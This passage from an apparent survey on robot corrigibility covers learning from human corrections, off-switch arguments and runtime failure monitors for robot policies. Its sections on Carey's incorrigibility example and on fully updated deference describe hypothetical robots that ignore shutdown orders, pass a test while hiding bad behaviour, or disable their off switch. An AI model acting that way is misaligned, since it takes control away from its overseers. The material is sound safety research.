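A simplified case shows how step 3 works, with two dimensions, λ = 1, and only the downward part of a push affecting height. If someone pushes with a strength of 5 downwards and 1 sideways, ‖u‖² is 26 and ‖u*‖² is 25, so the estimate of β is 1. If they push 3 downwards and 4 sideways, ‖u‖² is 25 and ‖u*‖² is 9, so the estimate is about 0.06. In the second case, a push of 3 straight down would have lowered the arm as much with less effort, so the person probably wasn't trying to change its height. If w is 10% for that push, the arm learns a tenth as much about height as it would if w were 100%.

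### Tests with three groups of people

The 2020 experiments used a seven-jointed arm and three groups of 12 people. The first group gave complete demonstrations by guiding the arm, which held a cup of coffee, from a shelf to a table and past a laptop. The software used three features: efficiency of movement, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. It analysed the demonstrations afterwards, so there was time for the full calculation, which covered 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

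When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, the software assigned high confidence to the correct weights in 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the software did not represent, it assigned low confidence to every combination of weights. The researchers had hoped for both results.

From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. The software wrongly concluded, with high confidence, that the people who demonstrated those paths cared about the laptop. Two explanations fitted the same behaviour, as with the arm that learned to choose a bag by the camera's position, but here the software's list included only one of them. Other people's paths passed close to the laptop and produced low confidence, so combining varied demonstrations reduced the error.

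People's habits also caused difficulty. The software's ideal way to keep a cup near the table was to lower it immediately, but most people lowered it gradually. The software's estimate from a single demonstration was therefore uncertain, but all 12 together produced the right weights.

The second group corrected an arm that was not learning, so the researchers could later vary which features the software had. Estimates of β were significantly higher when the software had the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). This group's pushes supplied the comparison values for step 4.

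The third group taught the arm in real time. The arm carried the cup too high in two tasks and at a tilt in the other two. In one task of each pair, the software lacked the feature that the participants had to correct. When the feature was missing, the new method produced paths significantly closer to the desired one than the fixed-β method did (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, the two methods did not differ significantly, though a test with 12 participants could easily miss a small drawback to the extra caution.

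Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate the arm significantly better at doing the task the way they wanted (p = 0.35). That is unsurprising, because the method keeps the arm from learning the wrong lesson but doesn't add missing features, so an arm with no feature for the cup's angle still can't learn to hold the cup upright.

A robot that can't explain an instruction must still decide whether to follow it. Milli and colleagues' simulated robot obeys. Bobu and colleagues' robot arm gives way during the push but then largely keeps its old plan, and they suggest that an assistive robot could discard such corrections. Hakuto-R did something similar with its laser readings, and the weakness is the same, because the person may be pushing the arm away from a hazard that its software does not represent. For a robot that shares a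 task with someone, Bobu and colleagues suggest stopping to ask when confidence is low for every hypothesis. That seems the better default whenever a person is within the arm's reach.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't establish whether low confidence comes from a missing feature or from a wrong model of how people err. They also warn that a richer set of hypotheses can explain almost any single push. That complicates the advice to give robots too many features. A longer list is less likely to omit a feature that matters, but an omission is then harder to detect and requires more varied evidence.

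### Asking about the gap

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) compares a person's demonstrations to try to find out what the person failed to convey. If the cup stays within a centimetre of the same height every time but passes the laptop at anything from 10 to 60 centimetres, the person has clearly specified the height. The distance from the laptop may be unimportant, or the person may have found it hard to control. The robot describes this uncertainty in words and requests demonstrations that address it. It recovered the person's preferences significantly better with these requests than with random ones.

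*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same signal to correct the robot's prior and to choose which questions to ask the person. It assumes that the robot already has a list of candidate features, which engineers may write by hand, learn from data or get from a language model given a description of the task. A language model might well suggest "distance from people", but if that feature is missing from the list, the robot will never ask about it.

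Even when a robot's list of possible goals is complete, it sometimes can't tell which goal a person has by watching them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes an "inference ceiling", which appears when the best action for one goal is also a best action for another. If the robot thinks someone is equally likely to want tea or soup, seeing them walk to the kitchen leaves those odds unchanged, however precisely it tracks the walk. The paper's remedy is for people to choose actions that reveal their goal, and for the robot to interpret those actions as deliberate hints. For example, someone who wants tea might pick up the kettle first.

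### Robots whose uncertainty excludes the truth

A robot that decides when to ask or defer still relies on its own probabilities. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens when a programming error has corrupted them. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.)

In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The person knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the robot gives each a 50% chance. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In one robot out of ten, a sign error makes the software calculate 2 + 52θ instead, which is either 2 or 54. Both exceed 1, so nothing the faulty robot could learn about θ would change its choice. It is still uncertain about θ, but it takes the risky action whatever the person orders.

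A faulty robot meets the bad case 5% of the time, which lowers the average value of building it by 2.5. All the other cases together can add at most 1.9, so building the robot produces a loss on average. An off switch that the robot may ignore does not help, because the faulty robot still calculates a higher expected value for carrying on. If separate code enforces the switch, the person can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, which yields 0.9 on average. But the loss returns if the robot can find a route that avoids the point where the switch works.

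Carey also found a way to defeat the test for missing features. Suppose a robot's software records a good action and a bad one as the same action. During the trial period, the robot predicts every order correctly because the person always seems to order that action. It passes the test and performs the bad version from then on, so if the good version was "shut down", the robot never shuts down.

The assumption that one robot in ten has a reversed sign is deliberately harsh, but the argument holds for any error that makes all of the robot's hypotheses favour the same wrong action. Carey recommended a small shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the software is wrong. This is the Simplex idea of a simple checker that can override a complex controller, and Carey thought it could be compatible with robots that learn what people want.

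### Fully updated deference

A more general objection applies even when the software has no bugs. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, which is about highly capable AI, points out that a machine may have an option the off-switch game leaves out. It could stop the person from switching it off, learn what the person wants from other evidence, and then act.

In the jar example, a robot that could learn the owner's wishes perfectly would expect 6 from this plan, the same as if it waited for a perfectly rational owner. If the owner errs 5% of the time, waiting yields only 5.5, so the robot does better by disabling the switch. The robot has reason to defer only while the person's decision is the best source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in their original paper.

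Designers might try to build a machine that expects to learn nothing from watching people, so that it never learns enough about what they want to stop deferring to them. According to Arbital, such a machine would have no reason to defer in the first place, because pressing an off switch is also human behaviour and the machine would expect to learn nothing from it.

Defenders of the uncertainty approach can reply that a machine that has correctly learned what people want no longer needs correcting. Arbital largely agrees, so the dispute is about whether anyone can choose starting hypotheses from which the evidence leads to the right answer. If nobody can, more evidence makes the machine more confident in a wrong answer, as it does with any misspecified model, and the machine stops accepting correction when people most need to correct it. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated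 Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that has settled on filling the universe with paperclips and is unsure only which colour people like best.

Present-day robot arms can't plan to disable their off switches, so the objection matters less for them, but a milder form of it is realistic. The robot in Milli and colleagues' paper assumes that a person's wishes stay fixed. After hundreds of orders, it could treat a new one as a mistake when the person has changed their mind.

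### Deference that does not depend on doubt

Several recent proposals therefore try to make machines accept correction without relying on uncertainty about what people want. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result applies only to an AI that is already trying to serve a person's interests, which nobody knows how to guarantee. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that the AI accepts changes to that goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adds a small set of separate goals and proves that they are sufficient in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. Its design counts an off switch as working only if the robot ends up off whenever it waits and the person answers "off". *The Oversight Game* (2025) leaves people's wishes aside and studies when to use human oversight if people have limited time for it.

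*The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses another possible approach, Christiano's suggestion that training could make deference stable by rewarding it and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown. A machine trained this way might still learn to defer only in situations like those in its training, just as other robots learned to follow a background colour.

Designers of robots already at work can treat orders to stop differently from orders to proceed, since a wrong order to proceed is usually more dangerous, as with the remote worker's "No" in Austin. If stopping is safe where the robot is, separate code can enforce an order to stop regardless of what the robot has inferred. A robot with contrary evidence can still question an order to proceed.

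## Robot arms that predict their own failures

A program can also order a robot to stop. A *runtime monitor* watches a robot while it works and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. The checks proposed for the cars in Tempe and San Francisco rely on conditions that engineers can write down, such as a stable label or a freely turning wheel. Engineers can write fewer such conditions for a learned robot policy, because its network turns camera images into movements without making its assumptions explicit. Monitors for these policies therefore learn from recorded runs how a task normally goes, and sometimes how it goes wrong.

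*Introspective perception for mobile robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) describes a forerunner of this approach that monitors only perception. The robot checked its perception software against its other sensors and against measurements from other moments. It recorded an error wherever the results conflicted, so nobody had to label errors by hand. A second program then learned to predict such errors from the raw sensor data. The usual formulas for a robot's uncertainty assume that its software has matched its data correctly, so they give error bars that are too small, like the rangefinder's error bar that ignored bias.

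Rabiee and Biswas distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the model, for instance when a stereo camera faces a textureless surface or a network sees a scene unlike its training data. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noisy or missing data, and a better model cannot remove it.

### Scoring an unfamiliar scene

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor for policies that learn from demonstrations. FIPER needs recordings of successful runs but no examples of failure, which can be dangerous to collect. It computes one score from the robot's observations and another from its planned actions.

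The first score measures novelty by a method called *random network distillation*:

1. A network with random weights converts each observation into a list of numbers. Its weights never change.
2. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers for observations from successful runs.
3. While the robot works, the distance between the two outputs is the novelty score.

The second network was not trained on unfamiliar observations, so its output for them tends to be further from the first network's. If the first network gives (2, −1) for a familiar scene and the second gives (1.9, −1.1), the distance is about 0.14. For an unfamiliar scene they might give (0.5, 3) and (1.5, 1), which are about 2.2 apart.

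Both networks work on the policy's compressed version of the image. This version omits much that is irrelevant to the task, so a harmless change in the background is less likely to raise the score. But it can also omit a difference that matters if the policy never learned to represent it.

Novelty is only undercutting evidence, because policies often succeed in unfamiliar scenes. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) tested three novelty detectors on simulated robots closing a box. When they changed the box's dimensions, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs, but all three detectors raised a false alarm in every successful run.

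### Scoring scattered plans

FIPER's second score uses the randomness in how these policies generate plans. From one image, a policy can produce many different *action chunks*, each a plan for the next 8 or 16 movements. The robot executes the first few movements of one chunk and then plans again.

Widely spread plans are not necessarily a bad sign, because an arm may be able to pass an obstacle on either side. FIPER therefore measures *entropy*. For each future step, it divides space into cells, counts the share p of sampled plans that put the gripper in each cell, and calculates

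−Σ p log₂ p

Suppose the policy samples 32 plans:

| Gripper positions in the 32 plans | Standard deviation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All in one cell | Near 0 | 0 bits |
| Half 10 cm to the left, half 10 cm to the right | 10 cm | 1 bit |
| Evenly over eight neighbouring 2 cm cells | 4.6 cm | 3 bits |

The second row has the widest spread, but its plans divide clearly between two routes. The plans in the third row lie closer together but follow no common route, and only the entropy reflects this. FIPER adds up the entropies of all the steps in a chunk. Highly varied demonstrations are a problem because they also raise the entropy of successful runs, and therefore the alarm threshold.

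FIPER sums each score over a sliding window of recent planning steps, so that a single odd image does not set off an alarm. It predicts a failure only when both sums exceed their thresholds.

### Five tasks

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones. They caused extra failures by changing the sizes or positions of objects. A false alarm here is any alarm during a successful run.

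| Task | Test runs | Failures caught | False alarms | False alarms with entropy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 400 | 75% | 43% | 46% |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 800 | 84% | 38% | 39% |
| Pushing a T-shaped object (simulated) | 300 | 98% | 56% | 57% |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel (real) | 20 | 100% | 30% | 36% |
| Pushing a chair under a table (real) | 20 | 100% | 7% | 40% |

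On average, FIPER caught 91% of failures and raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. Its *balanced accuracy* was 78%, the average of the 91% of failures it caught and the 65% of successful runs in which it raised no alarm. The best of four earlier methods reached 69%, and a monitor that always raises an alarm gets 50%.

The last column suggests that entropy accounted for most of the method's performance. Adding the novelty condition cut false alarms by only one to three percentage points in the simulated tasks, which had 1,500 test runs in total. Most of the average improvement came from the chair task, which had 20 runs.

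In the rope task, the researchers sometimes twisted the rope about its own axis, which changed how it bent. A twisted rope looked normal until the robot laid down one end and the rope sprang back, so a monitor that checked the scene only at the start would have missed the fault.

Whether these error rates are acceptable depends partly on how often the policy fails. If it fails in 100 of 1,000 runs, a monitor with FIPER's average rates catches 91 of those failures and raises 315 false alarms, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms are correct. If the policy fails half the time, nearly three quarters of the alarms are correct. The researchers acknowledge that the accuracy may be too low for an assembly line, where false alarms are costly.

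### Both signals or either

Römer and colleagues also tried raising an alarm when either score was too high. With the same type of threshold, this rule caught every failure but raised false alarms in 95% of successful runs, usually almost at once. With a stricter threshold, it caught 93% of failures and raised false alarms in 57% of successful runs. The researchers suggest this rule for settings where a failure could endanger people.

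Requiring both signals can miss two kinds of failure. A policy may consistently produce a bad plan in a strange scene, which raises only the novelty score, or produce scattered plans in a familiar scene, which raises only the entropy. This mattered little in these tests because failures tended to raise both scores. Even when the researchers had changed nothing in the scene, failed runs had higher average novelty scores than successful runs in altered scenes. Failures often make a familiar scene unfamiliar, since successful runs contain few images of, for example, a block on the floor.

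### Setting the threshold

FIPER can set its thresholds by *conformal prediction*, a method that ranks a new result among past ones without assuming how the scores are distributed. The simplest form uses only the highest score from each successful calibration run, because an alarm at any moment in a successful run is a false alarm. Suppose engineers have 99 such scores and want false alarms in at most 5% of successful runs.

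1. Add one new successful run, which makes 100 runs in all.
2. If the new run comes from the same conditions as the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any rank from 1st to 100th.
3. Set the threshold at the 95th smallest of the 99 calibration scores. The new run exceeds it only if it ranks 96th or higher among the 100.
4. Five of the 100 ranks meet that condition, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

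For M calibration runs and a target of δ, the threshold is the ⌈(M + 1)(1 − δ)⌉th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here, 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that engineers might have collected. For about nine sets in ten, the true rate is between 2% and 9%. With only ten runs, engineers cannot set a threshold that guarantees 5%, because the formula requires the 11th smallest of ten scores. Setting the threshold at the highest score guarantees only a rate of one in 11, or about 9%, and a 5% guarantee needs at least 19 runs. Römer and colleagues calibrated each of their real tasks on ten successful runs, as did Agia and colleagues with theirs, so no threshold could have given either group a 5% guarantee on those tasks.

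The bound applies only to successful runs, so it does not limit how many failures the program misses. A program that never raises an alarm satisfies it, and so does one that flags 5% of runs at random. Agia and colleagues point out that guaranteeing the detection of failures would require failed runs for calibration. The guarantee would then cover only failures like the recorded ones.

The bound also depends on step 2, which fails when conditions change. Römer and colleagues tried two kinds of threshold that carry the guarantee, with false-alarm targets from 1% to 10%, but false alarms occurred in an average of 13% of successful runs with one and 16% with the other. They attribute the excess to the altered scenes in their tests. They had also trained the novelty score on the runs they used for calibration, which the guarantee does not strictly allow. The innovation test in a lander's navigation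 filter has the same weakness.

FIPER's main results come from a more sensitive threshold that the guarantee does not cover. It sets a separate limit for each moment of the task, so a run has many chances to cross one. If a successful run had an independent 5% chance of crossing at each of 20 moments, 64% of such runs would raise a false alarm. Real scores change gradually, so the true figure is lower. But this threshold also caught 91% of failures, compared with 59% for a single constant limit that the guarantee does cover.

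### Plans that contradict each other

Agia and colleagues built a monitor, Sentinel, that detects a different sign of trouble, disagreement between a policy's successive plans. If a policy plans 16 movements and executes eight before planning again, the second half of the old plan covers the same moments as the first half of the new one. Sentinel's STAC component measures how much these halves differ. It samples many plans each time and calculates a statistical distance between the two sets, because a single pair might differ only in which side of an obstacle they pass. STAC adds up these distances during a run and raises an alarm when the total is unusually large. Like the changing labels at Tempe, contradictory plans are a reason to trust the policy less, but they don't show which plan is wrong.

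STAC detects erratic behaviour but largely misses a policy that repeats the same bad plan. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model, an AI model that answers questions about images or video. The model receives a description of the task, the video so far, the time elapsed and the time limit, and assesses whether the robot is making progress. In simulated tests where most policies failed in a consistent way, STAC alone caught 44% of failures. The combination caught 93%, but its false-alarm rate was 7 percentage points higher.

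When OpenAI's GPT-4o received only a single image of the box-closing task, it judged every run a failure, but with video it correctly recognized 91% of the successful runs. It took 14 seconds on average to answer, which the researchers considered fast enough for a robot that has stalled or drifted off course, but not for one about to hit something.

In 20 runs of a real robot pushing a chair, ten of which failed, STAC caught eight of the failures and the vision-language model caught nine. Together they caught all ten, with one false alarm. With so few failures, a monitor that catches only three in four on average would still catch all ten about one time in 18.

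On the T-shaped object, Agia and colleagues report a balanced accuracy above 90% for STAC, while Römer and colleagues measured 71% on recorded runs from the same source. One difference is that Römer's team summed STAC's distances over a sliding window instead of the whole run. They argue that whole-run totals detect failures mostly by their length, since a failing robot keeps going until time runs out, so the alarm comes late. They also found that STAC can misclassify a sensible decision as confusion. For example, just before an arm commits to one side of an obstacle, half its plans may go left and half right, and a moment later all of them go left.

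### Evidence inside the policy

A policy's network may contain signs of failure that its plans do not show. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, recorded the values in the last layer of several policies as they ran. On ten simulated tasks, the values from failing runs gathered in the same region, whatever the task. The researchers call this region the "failure zone". In one run, the values entered it after the arm dropped a pot.

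Gu and colleagues trained a small network to turn these values into a failure score, using both successful and failed runs labeled only by how each run ended. In simulation, its average AUC was about 0.82 on tasks it had trained on and 0.78 on new ones, where the best alternative scored 0.74. It added less than a millisecond to each planning step. The researchers also show examples from a real arm in which the alarm came after the policy had frozen or an object had slipped from the gripper.

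They also tried to predict failure from the probabilities that two of the policies assigned to their own actions. These probabilities gave almost no indication of whether a policy would succeed, with average AUCs between 0.48 and 0.62, where 0.5 is chance.

A single failure score does not explain what went wrong. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) tried to explain failures as well as detect them. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a policy's internal values as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They name a feature "gripper near bowl", for example, if the gripper is near the bowl at least 90% of the times the feature is active. They then check the name on runs they did not use to choose it.

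The alarm tracks how long each named feature stays active and how often it switches on and off. It combines these numbers in a weighted sum, so engineers can see which features raised the score. For example, when a gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too early. If "closing next" is active while "gripper near bowl" is not, the alarm reports an early closure.

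In simulation with the π0.5 policy, the monitor caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successes. A similar monitor that used all the internal values without names caught 95% and raised false alarms in 6%. Results for another policy were much weaker, with AUCs of 0.58 and 0.72 on its two tasks, because the researchers scored only the opening frames and many failures came later.

The real robot had to put a pot on a stove and then a lid on the pot. It failed in 11 of 19 attempts, always at the lid. The monitor caught 8 of the 11 failures and raised one false alarm in the 8 successes. Its median warning came two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. Its AUC was 0.84, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 1. With so few attempts, the true share of failures it would catch could be from about 39% to 94%. This monitor was the best of several versions that the researchers had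 specified in advance. Their main version had an AUC of 0.70, with an interval that included chance.

In a second real task, stacking cups, the best monitor detected all six failures at the second cup but none of the four at the first. It missed those four because the attempts ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned from.

The explanations were less reliable than the alarms. A language model used the feature record to write a short note on each failure, and it correctly identified only 3 of the 8 stove failures that the researchers could score. The most common confusion arose because features for holding the lid became active briefly in attempts where the hand never grasped it. Internal features show what a policy represents, which may be false. A monitor can detect contradictions among these features, but it will find none if the policy consistently represents an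 empty hand as holding a lid.

### The consequences of an action

The monitors described so far mostly judge the present state or the plan itself. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, added a forecast of what the plan will do. Suppose an arm holds a plate in the right place but is about to let go too high. The current image looks fine, and only the next action reveals the problem. ReAP works in two stages:

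1. A detector learns from images of successful and failed runs to give each scene a risk score. The training target is 0 throughout a successful run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 during a failed one.
2. A predictor takes the current scene and the proposed movements, and forecasts the detector's internal summary of the scene after those movements. The detector then scores the forecast.

ReAP's monitor raises an alarm if either the present or the forecast risk is too high. Raising an alarm when either score was high worked badly for FIPER but well for ReAP, probably because ReAP learns both its scores from actual failures, whereas FIPER's scores, novelty and entropy, can each be high for harmless reasons.

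Liu and colleagues checked that the predictor uses the proposed movements by replacing them with movements from another run of the same task. The predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. Combining the predictor with the detector raised accuracy only slightly, to 77%, but made alarms earlier on average.

They also compared several monitors on the same recordings of a real robot. The balanced accuracies were:

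| Task | ReAP | FIPER | SAFE | STAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding cloth | 71% | 51% | 69% | 61% |
| Stacking plates | 90% | 76% | 89% | 72% |
| Picking up cubes | 80% | 80% | 68% | 55% |

ReAP's own designers ran this comparison. ReAP and SAFE also had an advantage because they had learned from failures, while FIPER and STAC had only successful runs to learn from. No monitor exceeded 71% on folding cloth, and FIPER did barely better than guessing, even though it had done well on a rope task in its own tests.

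### A confident error in a familiar scene

The robot arm that chose a bag by the camera's position made the kind of mistake that is hardest for these monitors to detect. If such an arm reaches smoothly for the wrong bag, the novelty score stays low because the view is familiar, and the entropy stays low because the plans agree, so neither of FIPER's rules triggers an alarm. STAC finds no contradiction because each plan continues the last. ReAP's forecast would probably be accurate but still look harmless, because its detector uses images without the instruction and can't distinguish a requested snack bag lying neatly on a plate from one that nobody asked for.

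Checking the policy against a similar network may not help either. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes a method that estimates uncertainty by comparing the working policy with a second, independently trained model. Where the two disagree, at least one must be wrong. But if both learned from the same demonstrations, both could have learned to follow the camera. They would then agree on the wrong bag, just as cars running the same software can make the same error.

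Detecting this error requires information about the task that the policy lacks or does not use. Sentinel's vision-language model has some of this information because it receives a description of the task, which it can compare with the video. Agia and colleagues included it to catch policies that "confidently place an object in the wrong location". The model can still misread what it sees, as much newer models do in *Humanity's First Exam*, and it may detect that a bag is the wrong one only after the arm has picked it up.

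A monitor like SAFE could also learn from labelled failures. If its training runs included that mistake, correctly labelled, it could learn which internal values accompany the wrong choice. Similarly, introspective perception lets a robot whose stereo camera keeps misjudging a blank wall learn from another sensor to distrust the camera there, even when the wall is familiar. Both methods need the error to happen first, where someone or something can recognise it.

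A monitor trained on failures can also learn a shortcut. If every failed training run took place in dim light, the monitor may learn to detect dim light instead of failure. It would then score well on similar test runs but raise false alarms in dim rooms and miss the same failures in daylight. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) therefore recommends testing a monitor on kinds of visual change that were absent from its training, to see whether it detects the coming failure or only the change. To check whether the monitor also detects confident errors in familiar scenes, the test needs failed runs in which nothing about the scene has changed.

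## Whether the alarms come in time and what follows them

A monitor's alarms can also reflect elapsed time rather than failure. A successful test run usually ends as soon as the robot finishes its task, while a failed one continues until a time limit. Longer runs give the monitor more chances to raise an alarm, so it may flag more failed runs than successful ones even if it detects nothing wrong.

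### A clock that outscores failure detectors

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, measured how much of the published accuracy of robot monitors this effect could explain. They built a dummy monitor whose only score is the number of steps so far, and put it through the same calibration and alarm rules as the real ones. On recordings from FIPER's five tasks, the results were:

| Task | Balanced accuracy: FIPER | Clock | Time-weighted accuracy: FIPER | Clock | FIPER, runs still going at a quarter of the time limit |
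|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 66% | 73% | 54% | 51% | 55% |
| Stacking blocks | 73% | 50% | 62% | 50% | 60% |
| Pushing a T-shaped object | 71% | 97% | 55% | 53% | 53% |
| Folding a rope | 85% | 85% | 68% | 50% | 67% |
| Pushing a chair | 97% | 100% | 84% | 83% | Too few runs |

Time-weighted accuracy gives less credit for later alarms, so catching a failure halfway to the time limit earns half a point. The last column compares only runs that are still going at the same moment. The clock reads the same for all of them, so it scores exactly 50%.

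With the T-shaped object, every failed run lasted until the 38-step limit. The clock flagged all of them and only 6% of the successful runs, because the other 94% had ended before it went off. But its time-weighted score implies that its alarms came about nine-tenths of the way to the limit. FIPER's alarms came about a third of the way through, but it also flagged 56% of the successful runs. Among runs still going at the quarter mark, FIPER did no better than chance on this task.

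Anyone can calculate the effect of run length without building a monitor. If a share S of successful runs and a share F of failed runs have ended by some step, a clock that raises its alarm at that step has a balanced accuracy of ½(1 + S − F). For the T-shaped object, this is ½(1 + 0.94 − 0), or 97%. The highest value over all steps is the best a clock can achieve. This maximum was at least 76% in 21 of the 25 sets of recordings that Li and colleagues examined, which came from the FIPER, Sentinel and SAFE projects. For stacking blocks it was 99%, but the clock in the table scored only 50% because the threshold set from its calibration runs was poor.

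On Sentinel's recordings of a real robot pushing a chair, the clock scored 90% and GPT-4o scored 95%, a difference that could easily be chance with 20 runs. Li and colleagues also tested the cause directly in 816 new simulated runs of a policy called GR00T N1.7. The clock's balanced accuracy was 50% when every run lasted equally long and 96.5% when successful runs stopped at success.

High balanced accuracy on such recordings is poor evidence that a monitor has detected a slipping grasp. However, the audit doesn't establish that FIPER or Sentinel works by measuring time. Elapsed time is also available to a robot while it works, and the robot may reasonably use it.

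In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in another common measure, *AUROC*. This is the AUC used for the pneumonia models, here the chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one. All 262 failures in their simulations ended at the 220-step limit, so a program that only counted steps had a perfect AUROC of 1.000. Another simple monitor, which measured how long the gripper had gone without moving more than a centimetre, scored 0.979, but its score fell to 0.637 when the researchers let it use only the early part of each run.

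### Alarms after the last chance

An alarm is useful only if the robot can still act on the problem. To find out when it becomes too late, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy every 8 or 10 steps. They restarted from each saved point several times and tried two responses. In one, the policy carried on. In the other, the arm paused, put down anything it was holding and drew back before the policy resumed. They called a point recoverable if, by a cautious estimate, at least one response succeeded half the time.

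The policy OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 of 481 altered scenes. In only 14 of these failures was there a saved point from which the policy could recover by carrying on. Adding the scripted response as an option raised the number to 34. In the other 32, neither carrying on nor the scripted response worked well enough from any saved point, so even an instant alarm would have made little difference without a better response.

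In the 34 recoverable failures, the last chance to recover came at a median of step 64, while the gripper monitor raised its alarms on failed runs at step 133 on average. The chance to recover can also pass before anything looks wrong. When the policy carried on and later dropped an object, the drop came a median of 34 steps after the last recoverable point. Late alarms are only partly due to the monitors, since random alarms would also have come too late in about 73% of the recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures.

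The scripted response did not always help. When the researchers weakened the policy by adding heavy noise to its movements, 51 of 87 failures were recoverable if the policy carried on, but only 41 were recoverable with the scripted response.

### One false alarm against fourteen correct ones

Stopping an attempt early can save time even when the attempt can't be rescued. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared the time saved this way with the time lost by stopping attempts that would have succeeded. They assumed that resetting the scene takes ten times as long as a typical successful attempt.

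For OpenVLA-OFT, a typical success takes 97 steps, so each step counts as about 0.001 resets. A correct alarm at step 133 saves the remaining 87 steps, or about 0.09 resets. A reset is still needed, because the attempt would have failed anyway. A false alarm adds a reset and a new attempt but saves the time left in the old one, for a net loss of about 1.24 resets. One false alarm therefore cancels the savings from about 14 correct ones.

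The policy failed in 13.7% of attempts, and the gripper monitor caught 88% of those failures. At these rates, the monitor would have left the cost per completed task unchanged if it had raised false alarms in 1% of successful attempts. It raised them in 7.25%, and using it increased that cost by 28%, even though about two-thirds of its alarms were correct. Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would have increased the cost if its false-alarm rate had exceeded about 3%.

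The result depends on the penalty assumed for a reset, but cutting that penalty to a fifth relative to time did not reverse it. The researchers also used software to select the alarm thresholds that minimised the overall penalty on separate recordings. In five of eight cases, these thresholds produced no alarms in the final test.

### When failures are rare

A robot in regular use should fail much less often than the robots in these tests. Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 fails, and that a monitor catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms in 5% of successful attempts. In 100,000 attempts:

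- 100 fail, and the monitor catches 90 of them.
- 99,900 succeed, and the monitor raises an alarm in 4,995 of them.

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are real, or 1.8%, compared with about 95% in a test where half the attempts fail.

At 1,000 attempts a day, an operator would get about 51 alarms, and on average fewer than one would be real. An operator who dismissed them all without checking would be right more than 98% of the time, and would soon have little reason to check. At Tempe, the operator stopped watching a system that rarely failed. Frequent false alarms can cause the same inattention in operators who have a monitor to help them.

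Repeated alarms don't wear down a robot's attention, but a robot that stops at every alarm would interrupt about 50 good attempts a day to catch one bad one. If stopping always prevents the harm, it is worthwhile whenever a failure is more than about 56 times as bad as a needless stop, which is easily true of an injury but not of a dropped sponge. Stopping can itself be dangerous, for instance on a freeway, and Uber suppressed hard braking for a second because it feared false alarms.

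For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%. Guaranteeing that rate by conformal prediction would take more than 1,100 successful calibration runs, and FIPER used ten for each real task. Thresholds also transfer poorly to new tasks. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set a monitor modelled on SAFE to raise false alarms in 5% of successful runs, but on new tasks it raised them in 26.5%.

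A second monitor can help if its errors are independent of the first's. If both have the same error rates and the robot acts only when they agree, the pair catches 81 of the 100 failures and raises about 250 false alarms, so nearly a quarter of the alarms are real. The second monitor would help much less if both reacted to elapsed time.

### Rewording the instruction, then taking over

Even when an alarm is correct and early enough, the robot needs something better to do. In *Body and Soul*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) first examined 193 failures of Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a policy for household tasks, in a simulated kitchen to find out what usually goes wrong. They estimate that the robot chose the wrong target, such as the wrong burner knob, in 24% of failures, and lost track of the order of steps or its progress in 19%. In one case it had to put two pieces of broccoli in a pot and then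 stir, but it began stirring after the first. Another 53% were physical failures, such as missed grasps.

Their system, RoboHarness-Zero, leaves the policy unchanged and has a vision-language model supervise it:

1. The policy receives the full instruction and controls the robot. The model makes its own plan of the steps.
2. About every eight seconds of simulated motion, the model looks at the camera images and judges whether the current step has advanced. For example, the gripper may have come at least 2 centimetres closer to its target than before.
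3. If the step has stalled or the target is wrong, the model usually rewords the instruction first.
4. After two physical failures on the same step, or sooner after a serious error such as grasping the wrong object, the model may briefly move the robot itself. It then hands control back to the policy.

The robot was asked to put a tool for peeling a cucumber on a cutting board, but it left the peeler in the drawer. The model's instruction was "Place the green-handled peeler on the cutting board", but the robot delivered a knife. The model then guided the gripper to the peeler, and the policy finished the task. Novelty and entropy scores tend to miss confident errors like this one.

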